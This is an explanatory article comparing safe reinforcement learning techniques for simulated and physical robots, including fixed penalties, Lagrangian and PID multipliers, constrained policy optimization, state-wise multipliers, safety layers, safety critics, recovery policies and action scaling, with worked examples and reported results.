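The running robot comes from a task called Ant-Circle. It earns reward for following a circle with a radius of 10, but has to stay within 3 units of a line through the centre. Achiam and colleagues trained it with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50. A weight of 1 produced policies that maximised reward but had huge costs, while a weight of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. The policies with a weight of 5 may have failed because a robot that can't yet run gains little by moving and risks a penalty, rather than because of the task's geometry. Achiam and colleagues didn't try weights between 1 and 5 or raise the weight gradually. The comparison also didn't fully test training without a safety network, because the penalised cost included a learned prediction of whether the robot would leave the safe area within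 20 steps.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried penalty weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on a simulated quadrotor flying a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits. Without a safety filter, the trained policies returned 222, 229, 222 and 207 respectively, out of a maximum of 250, and all of them still broke the constraints. Violations occurred in 83% of training steps with no penalty, 67% at a weight of 0.1 and 75% at a weight of 1. Training didn't converge with weights above 1 or when episodes ended at a violation. The task was hard for other methods too, as constrained policy optimization and another safe-learning method failed to converge.

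A newer comparison is more favourable to penalties. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tests penalty baselines that subtract either 1 or 1,000 from the reward for each step that violates a constraint, in two tracking tasks. In the first, a simulated vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but has to keep its position within 1.8 metres of the centre and its heading within 60 degrees. In the second, a quadrotor follows a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but has to stay below a 3-metre ceiling. The penalty baselines used soft actor-critic (SAC), and the other two baselines had a cost budget of zero. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The errors below are averages over the middle half of the runs.

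| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC with a multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The reward formula explains why the low penalty failed on the vehicle task. At the peak of the path, staying at the edge of the lane means an error of 0.7 metres, which lowers the reward by about 7.6 per step, while the penalty for crossing the edge is only 1. The high penalty is more than 100 times the reward that a step outside the lane can gain, and it produced a safe but cautious policy. Some of that caution was unnecessary, since the paper's own method had an error of 0.53 metres with no violations. Yun and colleagues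 didn't test a penalty weight such as 20, so their results don't show how well a tuned penalty would have done.

On the quadrotor, the high penalty was safer and more accurate than the multiplier, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres. But both tasks forbid any violation, which suits a large fixed weight. *ReLOAD* makes an exception to its warning when the limit is close to the lowest or highest achievable value, because one objective then dominates and a fixed weight comes close to the right policy. A budget of 25, with a good policy between these extremes like Y, would be a harder test.

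## The case for a cost budget enforced by a cost critic and a multiplier

A designer can also leave the reward alone and state the limit separately, as a cost budget. In the main defence of this approach, Ray and colleagues argue that designers should specify safety apart from task performance, and that constraints are the natural way to do so. They point to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it out of the circumstances that lead to harm. They don't endorse a particular algorithm.

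A budget is also easy to check. If the half-cheetah's average cost over many test episodes is 18, it meets a budget of 25, and the tester doesn't need to know how it was trained. Test runs can't show whether a policy meets a penalty weight of 3. The same budget can apply to very different methods. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a software library, uses a cost limit of 25 for all 16 constrained algorithms it covers.

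### If the cost function is wrong

Ray and colleagues discuss an objection from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their users intend. A reward function can look right and still produce harmful behaviour, and so can a cost function. The objection is that constraints therefore only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with proposed remedies. For example, the techniques used to learn reward functions from human judgements, instead of writing them by hand, can also learn cost functions. They also conjecture that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes the safety part easier to learn and reuse. A cost for striking a person applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use in learning to assemble another.

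This doesn't show that costs are harder to get wrong. The half-cheetah's cost is 1 at both 3.3 and 6.4 metres per second, so the best policy spends its 25 permitted steps at top speed. If danger grows with speed, enforcing the budget perfectly still produces the wrong behaviour. The argument about reuse is also stronger for the cost function than for the networks trained on it. A cost critic predicts the cost of the current policy, so it needs retraining when a new task changes the policy. Ray and colleagues list as an open problem whether a robot would stay within its limits after such a change.

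### Turning the budget into an adjustable penalty

The Lagrangian combines the return J(π) and the limit on average cost, C(π) ≤ d, using a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a given policy, consider the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is under budget, any positive λ would raise L, so the smallest value comes from λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). In short:

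min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) = J(π) if C(π) ≤ d, and −∞ otherwise

The policy that maximises this quantity is therefore the best policy within budget.

Training adjusts the policy and the multiplier together. The term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so raising L means raising the return for a reward of r − λc, the penalised reward of the previous section with λ in place of a fixed weight. For the multiplier, the slope of L is d − C(π), so a downhill step of size η gives:

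λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The multiplier comes to rest only if the cost equals the budget, or if λ is zero and the policy is within budget anyway.

At the solution, the multiplier λ is the extra return that one more unit of budget would allow. For the half-cheetah, λ is about 3.21, which is also the threshold for a fixed penalty. Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier is updated to push the cost towards the budget of 25, whether the cost is above or below it.

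### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian applies this update to the actor-critic algorithm PPO. In Ray and colleagues' experiments with their two simpler robots, each round used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, and a full run of 10 million steps had about 333 rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. The policy runs for 30 episodes. The algorithm records the state, action, reward and cost at every step, and averages the total cost per episode.
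2. The algorithm fits the reward critic to the discounted rewards that followed each state, and the cost critic to the discounted costs.
3. For each recorded action, it uses the critics to estimate a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c, then combines them as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).
4. It makes actions with a positive combined advantage more probable and the others less probable. PPO's "clipping" removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round.
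5. It compares the average episode cost with d and updates λ.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. With λ at 0.5, the combined advantage is (2 − 1.5)/1.5, or 0.33, so the action becomes more probable. With λ at 1, it is −0.5, and the action becomes less probable.

The division by 1 + λ comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which uses it to keep a large λ from causing an oversized change to the policy. Their version updates λ before the policy. They also explain that the reward and the cost need separate critics because a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed. With two critics, a change in λ alters only the weighting between them, so both remain valid.

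The measured cost in step 5 shows whether the policy is over budget, and the cost critic in step 3 estimates which actions are responsible. The measured cost therefore reveals an overrun even when the critic is poor, but a poor critic can make the policy give up the wrong actions, in which case the cost stays high and λ keeps rising. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) similarly attributes instability in learning the multiplier to inaccurate predictions of unsafe behaviour.

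SAC-Lagrangian uses soft actor-critic, which trains on a store of past steps instead of discarding them after each round. Its critics score actions as well as states. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) learns to match c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The actor then maximises

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

plus soft actor-critic's usual bonus for randomness. Much of the stored data comes from older policies, so its average cost doesn't measure the current one. The multiplier's update has to use recent episodes or the cost critic's own prediction.

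If the multiplier update uses the critic, the budget has to be in discounted units. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) converts a limit of 10% unsafe steps into a discounted cost of 10, which corresponds to a γ of 0.99. By the same conversion, 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 become a discounted budget of 2.5. Using the critic also removes the protection that measured costs give PPO-Lagrangian, because a critic that underestimates cost also lowers the penalty.

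### Delay, overshoot and PID control

In this example, the budget is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at 0. The average episode cost is 60, 40 and 20 in three successive rounds. The last column of the table adds a correction explained below.

| Round | Episode cost | Cost minus budget | λ after the usual update | λ with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
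| 2 | 40 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The usual multiplier is 0.01 times the running total of overruns, so it rises as long as the policy is over budget, even if the cost is falling fast. After round 3 the policy is within budget, but λ is higher than it was after the worst round. The penalty keeps pushing the cost down, and the policy gives up return it could have kept. The multiplier then declines until it is too low to hold the cost at 25, and the cycle can start again. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. The multiplier ran a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. An integral controller responds only to accumulated error, and they identify this lag as typical of a badly tuned one.

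λ can also fall much more slowly than it rises. An episode's cost can't be below 0, so λ can fall by at most 0.25 per round. A half-cheetah that speeds at every step has a cost of 1,000, which raises λ by 9.75 in one round, and undoing that takes at least 39 rounds. The best policy changes abruptly at a λ of 3.21, so the cost can stay near 25 only because each update changes the policy slightly.

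Stooke and colleagues replace the update with PID control, a standard engineering rule for holding a quantity at a set level. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev))

I is the running total of C − d, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero, and C_prev is the previous round's cost. Each K value sets the strength of its term. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is essentially the usual update.

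The proportional term responds to the present overrun. The last column of the table shows λ with K_P and K_I both at 0.01. It is highest after the worst round and falls as soon as the cost does. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the policy exceeds the budget. With K_D at 0.01, a rise in cost from 10 to 20 adds 0.1 to the penalty. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows a recovery.

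In Stooke and colleagues' tests on a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at cost limits from 50 to 200. A much larger K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but it made λ swing between extremes and lowered the return. Adding the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

They also address sensitivity to the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, the algorithm can still find the new λ, but its step sizes are ten times too small. When they rescaled the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part, training on a simple navigation task was almost identical with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their usual size.

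Later tests are less favourable to PID control. *Sauté RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the usual multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In their 2026 paper on multiplier networks, Zhang and colleagues found that PID partly reduced oscillations but often lowered the final return. The arithmetic shows why the extra terms can help, but not that three settings are easier to tune on a new task than one.

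### Other ways to use the cost estimate

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, works out a new penalty for each update, so it has no accumulated total to unwind. Achiam and colleagues choose the policy change with the largest expected reward advantage, subject to two limits:

C(π_old) + E[A_c]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
average KL divergence between the new and old policies ≤ δ

The cost limit applies to the current policy's measured discounted cost plus the predicted change in cost under the new policy. If the measured cost is 20, the budget is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.05. The other limit defines a trust region by keeping the KL divergence small. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, so this limit keeps the new policy close to the data that trained the critics.

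Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the budget d by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, in absolute value. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 1,400ε. But if the cost is 0 or 1 per step, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so for a budget of 25 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.05. The guarantee also applies only to the exact update, which the practical algorithm approximates.

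Ray and colleagues found that these approximations left CPO over budget on nearly all Safety Gym tasks, whereas multipliers kept costs close to the limit. This contradicted the 2017 results, although Achiam is an author of both papers. However, the later version of CPO left out the original's learned failure predictor. Mhamed and Gu point out that CPO also needs more computation than PPO-Lagrangian because it uses second-order information about how the policy's output changes with its weights.

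*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), or FOCOPS, starts from the same two limits but avoids the second-order calculation. It first ignores the network and asks what action probabilities would be best if it could set them freely in every state. *CSPO* gives the answer, written here with λ for the multiplier and β for a setting that controls the size of the change:

π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp[(A_r − λA_c)/β]

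For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, and with β at 1, the algorithm multiplies the action's probability by 1.65 if λ is 0.5 and by 0.37 if λ is 1. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one and trains the policy network to match them as closely as it can.

P3O penalises only the predicted cost above the budget. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) combines this penalty with PPO's clipping instead of a trust region, so each update is a single unconstrained problem. Designers seldom know in advance how large the penalty's weight must be. According to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), P3O raises the weight progressively while the policy violates the constraint. Unlike a multiplier, the weight doesn't have to come down again, because it has no effect once the policy is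 within budget.

*CRPO* (2020) has no penalty weight, so there is no multiplier to lag behind. As Tomilin and colleagues describe it, the algorithm takes a step to raise reward if the estimated cost is within the limit, and a step to lower cost otherwise. For episode costs of 60, 40 and 20, it would take two cost steps and then a reward step. This rule is abrupt. An update uses only the cost objective at a cost of 26 and only the reward objective at 24, so estimation errors near the budget can switch the objective from one round to the next.

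### A multiplier for each state

All these methods limit the average cost over starting states, so a policy can go far over budget from some states if it is under budget from others. Ma and colleagues object to this and require the expected cost to be within d from every starting state where that is possible. They illustrate the exception with a braking car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop, so no policy can prevent a crash if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead. They call a state feasible if some policy keeps the expected cost from that state within d, which is the same as avoiding every violation only when d is zero.

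Feasible Actor-Critic therefore trains a network to output a separate multiplier, λ(s), for each state. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which includes a version of the method, passes the output through the function log(1 + eˣ) to keep it positive. The actor maximises Q_r(s, a) − λ(s)Q_c(s, a), as in SAC-Lagrangian except that the multiplier depends on the state.

The multiplier network's update raises λ(s) where the predicted cost is above d and lowers it where the cost is below d. In theory, λ(s) is therefore zero where the constraint has no effect, positive but finite where the constraint is only just met, and unbounded where no policy can meet it. In practice, Ma and colleagues treated values above 2 as unbounded. In one episode, the multiplier exceeded 2 when a moving block was in the robot's way, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier fell as the block moved off and reached zero on the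 clear stretch to the goal. They chose this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such readings are right.

In 100 test episodes on each of two navigation tasks, the final Feasible Actor-Critic policies exceeded the limit of 10% unsafe steps in 3 and 8 episodes, compared with 66 and 47 for PPO-Lagrangian. They earned lower returns, however, and were more cautious on average, with about 6% unsafe steps instead of 10 to 11%. A single multiplier with a stricter budget might have prevented many of the same episodes from going over the limit. The methods also used different base algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of state-dependent multipliers.

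### Why multiplier networks oscillate, and what ALaM changes

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still oscillates. They reduce the oscillation by updating the multiplier less often than the policy and by waiting to train it until the predicted cost is near the limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute oscillation to forgetting, as well as to the usual delay and the spread of overshoots to nearby states. The training data changes as the policy changes, so the network may forget the penalty for a state that is still dangerous.

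A network with one weight shows a further problem. Let λ(x) = wx, and suppose state x = 1 is exactly at its limit and state x = 2 is over its limit by 1. With a step size of 0.1, the intended update adds 0.1 to λ(2) and leaves λ(1) unchanged. Gradient ascent multiplies the overrun by the slope of λ(2) with respect to w, which is 2, so w rises by 0.2. This raises λ(2) by 0.4, four times the intended amount, and raises λ(1) by 0.2 when it should not change.

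ALaM, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, instead calculates a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

F(s) is the predicted cost from the state minus the tolerance, and ρ is a positive penalty factor. In the one-weight example with ρ = 0.1, the least-squares fit raises w by 0.04, so λ(2) rises by 0.08 and λ(1) by 0.04. The multipliers for the two states still can't change independently, but the update no longer overshoots. In practice, ALaM takes five small steps towards the targets after every 200 policy updates.

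ALaM's quadratic penalty makes the effective weight on cost in the policy's objective max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)), the same expression as the target. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at 5, the weight is 1.5 for a state 0.2 over its limit and 0.25 for a state 0.05 under it, even before the multiplier network changes. The penalty acts much like the proportional term in PID control, a similarity that Stooke and colleagues had noted for quadratic penalties in general. The algorithm raises ρ by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

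Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM with soft actor-critic on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of 4 million steps for each. Averaged across the tasks, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost among the methods they compared. Their version of Feasible Actor-Critic oscillated severely. It used the same base algorithm as ALaM, so this comparison is fairer than the one from 2021. When they kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent instead of regression, oscillations increased and both return and safety got worse, so the regression step contributes to ALaM's performance beyond the effect of the penalty.

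The learned multipliers also made physical sense. In a navigation task, λ rose with the robot's speed around obstacles, because a faster robot takes longer to stop, and fell with speed inside them, because a faster robot leaves sooner. The older network gave nearly every position a high multiplier at high speed.

The convergence proof assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, that return is concave in the policy, and that predicted cost is convex in it. Zhang and colleagues say they need the last two conditions to guarantee a global solution, but neural network policies generally don't satisfy them. The experiments also use a stricter limit than an ordinary budget. ALaM's default tolerance is a discounted cost of 0.1 from each state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that allows about one unsafe step in 1,000, whereas a budget of 25 allows 25. The results are good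 evidence that ALaM can stabilise multipliers when almost no violations are allowed, but weaker evidence about whether it uses a larger budget well.

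## The case for predicting danger and correcting each action

A multiplier changes how a policy learns, but it doesn't check individual actions. If a half-cheetah trained with PPO-Lagrangian picks torques that will take it over the speed limit, the robot applies them, and the algorithm can make them less likely only in a later update. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) therefore argue that a constraint on expected cost is unsuitable when every state must be safe. They also point out that a policy can't learn from a penalty until it has violated the constraint often enough. They instead propose predicting the effect of each action and, if necessary, changing the action before the robot carries it out.

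In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) argue for using separate networks for the task and for safety. Learning a task requires exploration, while avoiding violations restricts it, so a single policy trained for both has conflicting objectives. With separate networks, the task policy can maximise return while the other network handles safety.

### The smallest correction that meets a limit

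The *safety layer* of Dalal and colleagues applies to a quantity that the system can measure, such as a temperature, a speed or the distance to a wall. They call this quantity a safety signal. Let h(s) be the signal in the current state and H its upper limit. A network predicts the signal one step later as

h(s′) ≈ h(s) + g(s)·a

The network outputs g(s), which has one number for each component of the action. Each number gives the change in the signal per unit of that component. The half-cheetah would have six, one for each torque. The prediction is linear in the action, but g can depend on the state in complicated ways. Ten hidden units were enough in their experiments. They trained one such network per constraint on 1,000 episodes of random actions before the policy began to learn.

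If the policy proposes an action μ, the layer looks for the nearest action that keeps the predicted signal within its limit:

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to h + g·a ≤ H

If μ already meets the limit, it is the answer. Otherwise the answer lies exactly on the limit. The Lagrangian is ½‖a − μ‖² + λ(h + g·a − H), and setting its slope with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg. Putting this into h + g·a = H and solving for λ gives

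λ = max(0, (h + g·μ − H)/(g·g))
a* = μ − λg

The numerator is the predicted overrun. The layer calculates this λ from scratch for every action, so it has no running total that could lag or overshoot.

Suppose the signal is 0.6, the limit is 0.9, the sensitivity g is (0.5, 0) and the policy proposes (1, 0.2). The predicted signal is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is 0.2 above the limit. Then λ = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the corrected action is (1, 0.2) − 0.8 × (0.5, 0) = (0.6, 0.2). The new prediction is 0.9, equal to the limit. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the signal.

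With several constraints, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. This correction is exact if at most one constraint is active. Suppose a second signal is at 0.85, with a sensitivity of (0, 0.5) and the same limit of 0.9. The proposed action would take it to 0.95, but its λ of 0.2 is smaller than the first signal's, so the layer corrects the first signal and the second exceeds the limit. Dalal and colleagues argue that a robot avoiding walls usually has only one nearest wall, and they had no trouble in corners. For other systems, they suggest a general solver or a single signal that combines several constraints.

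### Four tasks without a violation

The experiments combined the safety layer with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities. In two tasks, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it sets the thrust of a spaceship that has to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ends the episode. The ball's region and the corridor are each one unit wide, and the layer's limits lie inside the real boundaries by 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship to allow for inertia.

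With the safety layer, none of the ten training runs on any of the four tasks had a violation. Dalal and colleagues also trained DDPG with a penalty near the boundaries instead of the layer, and tried six widths for the penalised zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task. But they kept the size of the penalty fixed, so a better-tuned penalty might have prevented more violations.

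The layer also sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks only the version with the layer converged. The spaceship earns its reward only at the target, so an untrained policy that keeps hitting walls rarely reaches it. This benefit depends on violations ending the episode. A half-cheetah earns more by speeding, and its episode continues afterwards, so correcting its actions would probably lower its return.

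The count of zero also excludes violations that occurred while collecting the safety layer's training data, which came from random actions in episodes that ended at a violation. For a real machine, existing logs would have to supply that data. Accuracy on the data also wasn't a reliable guide to safety. Holding one random action for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at each step, improved the model's predictions but made the layer perform worse.

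### Critics that look further ahead

A *safety critic* scores an action by the chance of a later failure, so it can reject an action whose consequences take several steps to appear. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs towards this target:

F(s) + (1 − F(s)) γ Q(s′, a′)

F(s) is 1 in a failure state, such as a robot lying on the ground, and 0 elsewhere. A failure ends the episode, so the target for Q in a failure state is 1. In any other state, the target is the predicted Q for the next state and action, multiplied by the discount factor γ. With γ at 1, Q would be the probability that the policy eventually fails. A lower γ gives less weight to distant failures.

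SQRL samples several actions from the policy, discards those with a critic score above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest score. The default threshold of 0.1 and default γ of 0.7 together limit how far ahead the critic is useful. An action certain to lead to failure in six steps scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so SQRL rejects it. If the failure is seven steps away, the score is about 0.08 and the action passes.

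A critic must be trained on examples of failure, so Srinivasan and colleagues pretrain it, together with a policy, on an easier version of the task where failures do little harm. Training then moves to the real task, where the critic screens every action and a multiplier pushes the policy toward actions that will pass.

They tried this on three simulated tasks:

- A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster speed, a third as often as with soft actor-critic alone.
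- An agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by going around them. It fell in 1% of the time during training. In a separate test, it took the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and the long way round with a threshold of 0.05.
- A robot hand had to turn a cube. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but soft actor-critic alone performed the task better.

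They also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold throughout training on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pretraining covered every state and action met later, and that a safe action is always available. The last assumption fails when a robot has tipped too far to recover. The authors say they didn't make these assumptions in their experiments.

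### Overestimating danger on purpose

A critic is least reliable for actions it has rarely seen, and an underestimate there lets a dangerous action through. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, bias the critic towards caution by adding a term to its training loss:

α × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of actions the policy would now choose)

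Minimising this term raises the predicted danger of the policy's current actions relative to actions already in the data. The weight α controls the size of the overestimate.

At each step, the method samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted probability of danger, if that probability is below a threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between the allowed failure probability, χ, and the failure rate in the previous round. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.03 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the previous failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no probability can fall below it, so the method takes the least dangerous action it has sampled.

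Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy satisfies

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term is the same as in the bound for constrained policy optimization. Overestimating danger makes the constraint stricter, which can offset the other errors. But with δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, Δ has to exceed about 14ε to cancel the last term. Because ε can't be calculated in advance, the paper uses its worst-case value of 2. Δ would then have to exceed about 28, but the critic's output is capped at 1. The bound explains why caution helps, but with these settings it can't guarantee a particular failure rate in the worst case.

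The experiments covered two navigation tasks with traps, two block-pushing tasks with a robot arm, and one walking task with a four-legged robot. The method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ at 0, failures occurred early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. According to the paper, some failures are unavoidable if the only safety information is a signal that a failure has happened.

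### Handing over to a recovery policy

Resampling works only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe action. If nearly all its proposals are to accelerate, 100 samples may not include one that brakes. Recovery RL instead trains a second policy to minimise the predicted danger. When the safety critic's score for the proposed action exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the recovery policy's action.

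Correcting actions creates a problem for training. Suppose the task policy proposes "forward" and the recovery policy moves the robot back. If the training data records "back", the task policy doesn't learn what happens when it proposes "forward" and may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action with the actual outcome, as though the recovery policy were part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

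The method pretrains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations, collected for example by steering a simulated robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where an arm had to lift one block without toppling others, removing pretraining hurt performance much more than stopping their updates during task training. The dataset for that task had 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results.

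The main comparison used six simulated tasks and scored each method by (successes + 1)/(violations + 1) over training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored 3 times higher on a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Most of the competing methods had the same pretrained safety critic, so this is good evidence that how a method uses its critic matters. But when violations are rare, the score is very sensitive to small differences in their number. With 100 successes, one violation gives a score of 50.5 and nine give 10.1.

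The type of recovery policy also mattered. On the block-lifting tasks, a version that planned with a learned model of the robot's motion did well, but a version without one did much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it or had taken over too late.

### Adjusting the action step by step

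A safety critic's score usually isn't linear in the action, so the safety layer's formula doesn't apply to it. Dalal and colleagues had tried correcting actions by gradient descent through a general network, but found it slow and numerically unstable. In 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, returned to the idea with a better starting point. (This is a different group from the one behind ALaM.)

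Their *unrolling safety layer* works in two stages. The policy first learns to maximise

Q_r − 5 × max(0, Q_c − 0.1)

so that its proposals are already close to safe. Before each action, the layer then calculates how the predicted long-term cost, Q_c, changes with each component and moves the action in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this up to 20 times, or until Q_c is at most 0.1. Each repetition changes a component by at most 0.05, so the total change can't exceed 1.

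The table shows results for two of the six tasks, averaged over five training runs. In the first, a four-legged robot has a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. In the second, a point robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. All the other versions build on TD3, an unconstrained actor-critic algorithm.

| Method | Running: return | Running: unsafe steps | Navigation: return | Navigation: unsafe steps |
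|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no constraint | 1,382 | 95.3% | 13.7 | 5.4% |
| Safety layer | 936 | 12.7% | 13.6 | 5.2% |
| Recovery RL | 966 | 15.1% | 12.2 | 4.1% |
| Single multiplier | 897 | 27.2% | 12.3 | 2.5% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 979 | 1.1% | 9.7 | 1.8% |
| Unrolling safety layer | 966 | 0.6% | 6.4 | 1.5% |

On the running task, the unrolling layer was the safest method and lost very little return compared with the other constrained methods. It was also the safest on the navigation task, but its return was less than half that of TD3. Feasible Actor-Critic, which does not correct actions, was nearly as safe on both tasks and had a higher return.

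The older safety layer was at a disadvantage in this comparison because every task used a cost of 0 or 1. Dalal and colleagues designed it for a smooth signal, such as speed, that shows when the system is approaching a limit.

Both stages of the unrolling layer were necessary on the running task. Without the correction, the trained policy was unsafe in 5% of steps. When the correction was used without the specially trained policy, 39% of steps were unsafe. The extra calculation raised the time per action from 0.5 to 2.5 milliseconds, which still allows 400 actions per second.

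### Scaling actions down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, use a gentler correction. A *regulator* network multiplies each component of the proposed action by its own factor, ρ, between 0 and 1. In the safety-layer example, factors of 0.6 and 1 would turn (1, 0.2) into the same corrected action, (0.6, 0.2). The regulator's inputs are the state, the proposed action and the higher of two cost critics' predictions. It learns by minimising

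βQ_c(s, ρa) − ν log ρ

summed over the components for the second term. The first part favours smaller actions wherever they lower the predicted cost. The second grows without limit as any factor approaches zero, which keeps the regulator from stopping the robot altogether. On a four-legged running task, β = 10 and ν = 0.0015 gave the best balance.

The weights determine how strongly the regulator reacts. Suppose an action has one component and its predicted cost rises in proportion to the scaled action, as kρ. The best factor is then ν/(βk), or 0.00015/k, up to a maximum of 1. At k = 0.0003 the regulator halves the action, and at k = 0.0015 it cuts it to a tenth. Because such small slopes have such large effects, an error in the cost critic could easily make the robot too cautious.

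Dawood and colleagues tested the regulator with soft actor-critic and TD3 on five speed-limited robots, with three training runs each. On the half-cheetah, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier accumulated 28 times as much cost during training as the soft actor-critic version and reached about a quarter of its return. The largest difference was on the two-legged Walker2d, where PPO with PID accumulated 126 times as much cost as the TD3 version. Such ratios partly reflect different targets, because the regulator is designed to bring cost to zero and the multiplier to bring it to a set budget.

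The comparison was closer with Safety Editor, another action-correcting method, which trains a second policy that can replace an action completely. Safety Editor accumulated 1.7 times as much cost as the soft actor-critic regulator on the half-cheetah, but only 0.48 times as much on Walker2d, while earning about a third of the return. In a separate test, a regulated robot finished a million training steps with a return of 2,571 and a total cost of 412, compared with the 25,000 allowed by a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. When the researchers added the strongest noise they tried to the robot's sensors and actions, the return fell to 1,510 and the total cost rose to 849.

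Scaling suits constraints that large actions tend to violate. Multiplying an action by a positive factor can weaken it but can't reverse its direction, so if a robot needs to brake and the policy outputs an acceleration, the regulator can at most let the robot coast. Dawood and colleagues list more general constraints as future work.

### Danger that the next step doesn't show

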